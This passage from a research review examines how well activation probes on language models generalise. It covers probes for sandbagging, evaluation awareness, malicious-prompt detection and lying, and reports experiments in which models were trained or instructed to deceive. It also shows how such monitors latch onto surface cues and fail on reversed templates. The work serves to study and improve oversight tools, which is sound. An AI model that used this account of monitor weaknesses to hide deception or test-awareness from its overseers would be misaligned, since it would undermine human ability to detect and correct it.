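Choosing components by their performance on the target requires target labels, so the search shows what is possible but is not a fair test of transfer. Yoo and Skapars also tried a method that needs no target labels. A language model read the role-play examples with the highest and lowest values for each component, described the contrast between them and rated how well that contrast would generalise. Keeping the 19 top-rated components raised AUROC from 0.706 to 0.881 on the reports but only from 0.606 to 0.662 on sandbagging.

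Another way to find the shared part is to fit a direction on each training template separately and keep the components on which the directions agree. Simply averaging the directions has a similar but cruder effect, because components that disagree partly cancel out.

### Curves for fine-tuned models

The closest measurements of the effect of template count come from work that fine-tunes the whole language model. They are only analogies for probes, because fine-tuning can change how the model represents a new wording, while training a probe leaves the model's activations fixed.

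In *Flip-Flop Consistency*, Hejabi, Rahmati and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct to give the same answer to different wordings of a question. They used three datasets, ANLI R1, R2 and R3, which ask whether one passage implies or contradicts another. Each dataset had 15 prompt formats, of which they held out 5 and trained on the first 5 and then on 10. On R1 and R2, both accuracy (measured by the F1 score) and agreement between held-out formats rose with more training formats. Results on R3 dipped slightly at 10 formats and recovered at 15, but those 15 appear to include the held-out formats.

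Sadrieh (2026), in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, gives a longer curve. Two small models learned 48 datasets using the first one, two or three templates for each, then larger sets averaging 5.3 and 6.3 templates. Scores are Rouge-L, which measures overlap with the correct answer on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Templates per dataset | Llama 3.2 1B, familiar tasks | Qwen3 0.6B, familiar tasks | Llama 3.2 1B, new tasks | Qwen3 0.6B, new tasks |
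|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.581 | 0.622 | 0.481 | 0.521 |
| 2 | 0.661 | 0.659 | 0.527 | 0.532 |
| 3 | 0.678 | 0.677 | 0.491 | 0.538 |
| about 5.3 | 0.705 | 0.698 | 0.522 | 0.548 |
| about 6.3 | 0.699 | 0.702 | 0.541 | 0.549 |

Accuracy on familiar tasks follows the expected pattern, but part of the rise comes from the test setup. Every model was tested on the same set of about five templates per dataset. Training on one template per dataset covered only a fraction of that set, while training on 5.3 covered all of it. The new-task results avoid this problem, and their gains are smaller and less regular.

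Llama's score on new tasks fell when Sadrieh added a third training template. Llama also did worse when trained on the third template alone than on the first or second alone. Because Sadrieh added templates in a fixed order, one poor template shows up as a dip in the curve. Averaging over random subsets of templates would have smoothed out the dip.

Sadrieh also tested whether choosing one good template could replace using several. He used scores from an earlier run to pick the apparently best and worst template for each dataset. On new tasks, Llama scored 0.449 when trained on the best templates, below the 0.481 it had scored with whichever template came first. Qwen scored higher with the worst templates (0.541) than with the best (0.532). The two models' best templates matched on only about 30 per cent of the datasets.

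## Can a probe pass these tests and still read surface features?

A probe can pass these tests and still read surface features if the training and test templates share those features. Holding out a template exposes a cue only if the cue behaves differently in that template. In Marks and Tegmark's example from the first section, Beijing and China are closely associated. A probe that relies on this association could correctly classify "The city of Beijing is in China", "Beijing lies within China" and many other affirmative wordings. It would also pass a test of paraphrase consistency, because rewording the sentence doesn't change the association.

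### A cue that every template shares

The signal model in the previous section split the difference between true and false items into a part common to all templates, a, and a part specific to each one, g_t. In practice, "all templates" means the researcher's pool. Suppose the pool also shares a surface cue, c:

true: m_t + a + c + g_t
false: m_t − a − c − g_t

Outside the pool, the cue may be missing or reversed. A probe trained on many templates from the pool points along a + c, because the g_t average out. Its signal-to-noise ratio on a new template from the pool is |a + c|/σ. On a template that reverses the cue, the ratio is

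(a + c) · (a − c) / (σ|a + c|) = (|a|² − |c|²) / (σ|a + c|)

which is negative whenever c is longer than a. With |a| = σ = 1, |c| = 1.5, a and c at right angles, and τ² = 3 as before, accuracy is:

| Training templates | New template from the pool | Cue missing | Cue reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 66% | 31% |
| 3 | 94% | 69% | 27% |
| 9 | 96% | 70% | 25% |
| No limit | 96% | 71% | 24% |

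The curve for the pool rises and flattens, as it would for a probe approaching surface invariance. Accuracy on the training templates would settle at the same 96 per cent, so the gap between seen and unseen templates closes too. But accuracy on reversed templates gets worse, because each added template makes the probe's direction a less noisy estimate of a + c. A flat template-count curve therefore shows that adding templates from the pool no longer raises accuracy on it, but the probe may still depend on surface features.

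A probe that used only *a* would score 84 per cent in every column, so a researcher choosing between the two probes by their accuracy on held-out templates would pick the wrong one.

A few reversed templates in the test set are enough to reveal the problem, but fixing it can take many more in the training set. If a quarter of the training templates reverse the cue, a difference-in-means probe scores only 46 per cent on reversed templates. Linear discriminant analysis scores about 71 per cent with the same training set, because it gives less weight to directions along which activations vary within a class. If the training set has equal numbers of each kind of template, the cue cancels and the difference-in-means probe scores 84 per cent on both.

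### Affirmative statements as the pool

The negation result from the first section, in which early-layer probes for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct ranked negated statements backwards, fits this pattern. To find out why, Poulis and colleagues measured how much of the truth-related variance in the activations lay along two directions that Lennart Bürger and colleagues proposed in 2024. One direction separates true statements from false ones whether or not they contain "not", like a in the model. The other also separates them, but its order reverses between affirmative and negated statements, like c.

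At layer 7, the direction that depends on negation explained about 0.38 of the variance and the general one about 0.1. At layer 12 they explained about 0.33 each, and by layer 16 the general direction was ahead. The model predicts reversed rankings while c is longer than a, scores near chance when they are equal, and correct rankings after that. The experiment agrees at least roughly, with reversal from layer 4 to layer 10 and good transfer in the middle layers. (The shares of variance don't translate exactly into the lengths of a and c.)

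A researcher with only affirmative templates would have no reason to avoid layer 7. Picking the earliest layer with a near-perfect score would select one of the reversed layers, no matter how many affirmative templates the researcher held out.

### Tests of the model, or just exam questions?

Probes for evaluation awareness are meant to detect whether a model takes a prompt to be a test. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* describes one for Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct that transferred well across datasets. It was trained on 203 entries built from direct questions, such as "Are you aware you're undergoing an LLM evaluation?", paired with the answers yes and no. The probe's direction is the average activation at one answer minus the average at the other.

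The probe's AUROC was 0.816 on a mixture of test and deployment prompts, compared with 0.584 for a classifier based on prompt length and 0.598 for one that counted special characters. The researchers had chosen the probe's layer by its score on this kind of data, so 0.816 is somewhat optimistic. But the probe also had high accuracy on several datasets from other sources, including school maths problems, graduate-level science questions and real chats.

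The two answers in a training pair follow the same question, so layout alone can't separate them. But in the test data, the evaluation prompts were mostly exam questions and the deployment prompts were mostly everyday requests. A direction that partly tracks layout would also transfer between datasets like these. Two results suggest that this probe's direction does partly track layout. Prompts that the probe classed as tests tended to have more structure or formatting, and some maths questions from the deployment data also scored as test-like.

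Devbunova's experiment from the first section separates the two properties by crossing them. Here are the full results, as the share of prompts that each probe labelled as tests at layer 24 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct:

| Prompts | Source | Trained on the usual contrast | Trained on all four groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test, benchmark layout | MMLU, ARC and GSM8K questions | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Test, casual layout | Opening lines from MuTual dialogues | 0.0% | 100.0% |
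| Ordinary use, casual layout | First messages from ShareGPT chats | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary use, benchmark layout | ShareGPT messages rewritten by DeepSeek-V3 | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The usual contrast uses only the groups in the first and third rows. Devbunova matched the lengths of those prompts, so length can't explain the 94.5 per cent. Formality can't explain it either, because when the chat messages were rewritten in an academic tone with the same layout, almost none were labelled as tests. The 94.5 per cent figure was also nearly the same at every layer reported, from 8 to 31.

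The 7.2 per cent figure is weaker evidence. Devbunova pooled the four groups and split them 80/20, so the test prompts came from the same sources as the training prompts. Because each group has a single source, a probe could score well by distinguishing benchmark questions and MuTual dialogues from ShareGPT messages and DeepSeek's phrasing. The opening line of a MuTual dialogue is also a poor substitute for a casually worded test.

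In the same study, neither probe labelled any of 920 prompts from two safety benchmarks, AdvBench and HarmBench, as tests. This supports the doubt, because a probe that had learned to detect evaluation in general should have caught some of them, even though they are worded as direct requests. A better check would be to add a second source to each group and hold it out.

The right verdict is also debatable, because the labels record where a prompt came from, whereas evaluation awareness concerns how the model classifies it. A model might well misclassify a chat message as a test once someone has rewritten it as a four-option question. If so, the probe correctly read the model's classification in many of those 94.5 per cent of cases. Settling this would require a separate measure of that classification, such as the model's behaviour on the same prompts.

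### Holding out whole datasets

Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, measured what happens when the source changes. The task was to detect malicious prompts, using 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the probe read the end of the user's message at the last layer. Fomin compared ordinary cross-validation with holding out each dataset in turn:

| Model | AUROC, cross-validation | AUROC, datasets held out |
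|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

The right-hand column pools scores from separately trained probes, so it could overstate the loss in ranking. Accuracy on individual datasets also fell, by widely varying amounts. On the jayavibhav dataset, the Llama probe scored 94.5 per cent when its training data included other prompts from that dataset and 69.1 per cent when it didn't. On SafeGuard, the figures were 97.9 and 96.7 per cent.

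A probe trained on these datasets can easily learn to recognise a prompt's source instead of the attack. Fomin merged two datasets that share a system prompt, leaving 17. Six of these contain only malicious prompts and five only harmless ones, so any feature that identifies one of those 11 datasets also reveals the label. A linear classifier identified a prompt's dataset from its activations with 89.1 per cent accuracy. But single-label datasets don't fully explain the accuracy gap, which still averaged 12.5 points on five datasets with a reasonable mix of both labels.

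One possible remedy is to remove the directions that identify the dataset. When Fomin removed the 16 most predictive ones, accuracy on held-out datasets fell by an average of 1.75 points, while removing 16 random directions hardly changed it. But accuracy rose by 21.4 points on one set of email attacks and fell by 34.4 on InjecAgent, a set of attacks hidden in the output of software tools. In terms of the model above, a and c are not at right angles here, so removing c also removes part of a.

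Six other remedies changed accuracy by −1.0 to +0.7 points. They included giving small datasets more weight, balancing the labels, and training the probe's inputs to hide the source. The most successful remedy, tested on Gemma, deleted features that looked like shortcuts.

To find shortcuts, Fomin used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each activation as a short list of active features from a large dictionary. A linear probe then gives each feature a weight, w. The stability of feature j is

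r_j = the smallest value of w_j(without dataset i) / w_j(with all datasets)

over all the datasets i. A value near 1 means that the weight doesn't depend on any one dataset. On Llama, 14 of the 50 features with the largest weights had a stability below 0.5. Six of those 14 were much more active on malicious prompts than on harmless ones, so a simple check of how often they fire would have passed them. One kept only 3 per cent of its weight when jayavibhav was missing.

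Yet deleting all 14 shortcut features changed the pooled AUROC by only 0.001, because other features compensated. Fomin therefore doesn't claim that the shortcuts cause the gap.

### What each kind of split leaves in place

The tests can be ranked by how much of the surface they replace:

| Held out | Cues that can still raise the score |
|---|---|
| Items | Anything tied to the templates, format or source |
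| Templates | Cues that the whole pool shares, such as the absence of "not" |
| Formats | Topic, tone and other habits of a source |
| Sources | Cues that separately built datasets have in common |

The results so far mostly follow this order. The attack detectors in *The Model's Tell* did no worse on new items but much worse on new wordings. Fomin's probe scored 0.084 lower on new sources. Holding out an entire category, such as all the harmful requests or all the indirect attacks, lowered its score by another 0.028.

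A held-out dataset can still be too similar to the training data to test a probe well. Accuracy on harmful requests was 71.1 per cent with one dataset held out and 44.6 per cent with the whole category held out. The category has only two datasets, AdvBench and HarmBench, and their activations are unusually similar, so what the probe learned from one partly carried over to the other. Fomin notes that holding out one dataset understates the loss of accuracy in real use when the remaining datasets share its methodology.

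The ranking isn't strict. A new dataset may reuse old templates, and one held-out template can differ more from the training data than a whole new source does. The more demanding splits also change the content, so part of the drop in performance may come from harder or different attacks. A researcher who wants to isolate the effect of wording still needs a held-out-template split, and can add a held-out source to check the template pool.

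### When two properties agree in every example

All these splits require some test examples where the cue and the property disagree. If the two agree throughout the data, no split can separate them. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, calls this perfect aliasing and demonstrates it with a simple game.

The system prompt gives a model a secret bit, 0 or 1. A user then claims to be an ally or a rival and asks for the bit. The model is supposed to tell an ally the true bit and a rival the opposite one. On ally trials, the prescribed answer is the true bit, so training a probe to predict either one uses the same inputs and labels and produces the same probe.

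On rival trials the two labels are always opposite. Swapping the labels turns every correctly ranked pair into an incorrectly ranked one, which gives

AUROC(prescribed answer) = 1 − AUROC(truth)

Jayabahu used reinforcement learning to train Gemma 2 9B to play the game, and the model lied on every rival trial in the evaluation. At the last layer, the probe trained on ally trials had an average AUROC of 0.006 for truth on rival trials, but the same scores give an AUROC of 0.994 for the prescribed answer. A probe trained on both kinds of trial had an AUROC of 1.000 for truth, so the first probe's low AUROC does not show that the model had learned to hide the truth.

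The mixed probe also had about twice as many training examples, including labelled rival trials, so separating the two properties may not explain the whole gain. Since the prompt states the bit, the probe could also be reading a copy of it. In a harder version, the model had to work out the bit by comparing two quantities. A mixed probe was at chance up to layer 16 of Gemma and reached 1.000 in deeper layers, which makes simple copying less likely. When Jayabahu trained it on two of the four templates for that version, it scored 0.93 to 0.98 on the other two. However, the model in that experiment was following an instruction to deceive, and did so less reliably.

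New ally templates would not have exposed the aliasing, because truth and the prescribed answer agree in those too. A good validation score on ally trials does not show that a probe will track truth on rival trials. In an experiment with Llama-3.1-8B, Jayabahu wrote 15 versions of the instruction about rivals, varying its wording and force. For one version, Jayabahu compared a probe refitted on that version's ally trials with a probe carried over from a reference version. Both classified every held-out ally trial correctly, but on the same rival trials, the refitted probe's AUROC for truth was 0.080 and the other's was 0.986.

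Refitted probes can also exaggerate how much wording changes the model. Across 14 versions, the refitted probes scored between 0.080 and 1.000 on rival trials, while the single carried-over probe never scored below 0.875.

Aliasing can be partial, and then it is possible to measure. Many deception probes train on replies given under an honest instruction and a deceptive one, so their label is the instruction rather than the lie. With equal numbers of each, the two labels agree on a share of trials equal to

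γ = ½[(1 − d_honest) + d_deceptive]

where each d is the rate at which the model lies under that instruction. Llama-3.1-8B lied on 11.8 per cent of the relevant trials under the honest instruction and 68.8 per cent under the deceptive one, so γ was 0.785. For Gemma 2 9B it was 1, because the model always obeyed.

Only trials on which the labels disagree can show which label a probe follows. Collecting 25 of them takes about 100 trials if γ is 0.75, 500 if it is 0.95 and 2,500 if it is 0.99, and is impossible if γ is 1.

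Jayabahu also inserted replies that stated no value, so they could not be lies. A probe still detected which instruction the model had received, with an AUROC of at least 0.989 on a random split and between 0.66 and 0.95 on new games with new instruction wordings. The held-out wordings showed that the probe depended partly on phrasing, but even a perfect score on them would not have shown that it detected lies.

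### Reversing the correlation on purpose

The way to deal with a suspected cue is to build data in which it points the wrong way. von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, built three such tests for probes that detect false statements:

- Likelihood: The prompt shows a long quiz that awards points for wrong answers, so the model is more likely to continue with a wrong answer than a right one.
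- Persona belief: The model plays a character who privately believes something false, for instance that 7 × 6 is 13, but it is free to disagree with the character.
- Compliance: The prompt demands an answer in, say, square brackets. The wrong answer obeys and the right one uses round brackets.

A probe that tracks truth should score near 1 on all three, and one that tracks the cue should score near 0. Two more tests used 15 personas with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther. In the ordinary version, true answers follow a neutral system prompt and false answers follow the persona's prompt, so the prompt alone reveals the label. In the shared version, both true and false answers follow the persona's prompt.

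These are AUROCs on Llama 3.3 70B for the new probe that von Klinski and colleagues propose and five of the earlier ones:

| Training data | Personas, ordinary | Personas, shared | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain and negated facts, in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Role-play with a reason to lie | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
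| Honest and untruthful instructions | 0.921 | 0.824 | 0.588 | 1.000 | 0.069 |
| Follow-up question, "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| Replies that repeat or contradict given facts | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| New probe: facts plus forced wrong answers | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The earlier probes in the table scored similarly on the ordinary persona test, but each failed at least one of the reversed tests. Compliance was the hardest of these. Only one earlier probe, built from the question "Are you being deceptive?", scored above 0.5 on compliance, and it scored 0.000 on persona belief.

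The new probe's training data includes questions about chemical symbols with an instruction to give the wrong answer. For example, the system prompt is an instruction to answer No to everything, the question is whether oxygen has the symbol O, and Yes is labeled honest. In these examples, the true answer is neither the compliant answer nor the likely one.

Its perfect scores on those two tests are unsurprising, since it trained on the same kind of conflict. The other columns are better evidence. Nothing in its training data targeted persona belief, yet its score there was 1.000, compared with 0.791 for the similar probe without the forced answers. On the shared personas it scored 0.976 instead of 0.885. (The new probe also had a third topic, so the forced answers may not deserve all the credit.)

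### Cues that nobody has named

A dataset can balance several known cues at once without including every combination of them. A cue does not affect a difference-in-means probe if it is equally common among true and false examples. The Plackett–Burman design, a standard statistical layout, achieves this balance for ten yes-or-no cues with only 12 kinds of example, whereas including every combination of truth and the ten cues would take 2¹¹, or 2,048. However, particular combinations of two cues can still be more common in one class.

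Both approaches need a list of cues, and the list is never complete. Farquhar and colleagues made a similar point with a theorem about probes trained without labels. Even with labels, a probe could be reading any feature that matches them throughout the training data.

A broad test can at least show that the list is incomplete. On Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe was nearly perfect on likelihood, persona belief and compliance, but its AUROC was 0.171 with shared personas. The model may be answering the follow-up question in character, so that a true statement counts as a lie when the persona is a flat-earther, but von Klinski and colleagues did not identify the cause.
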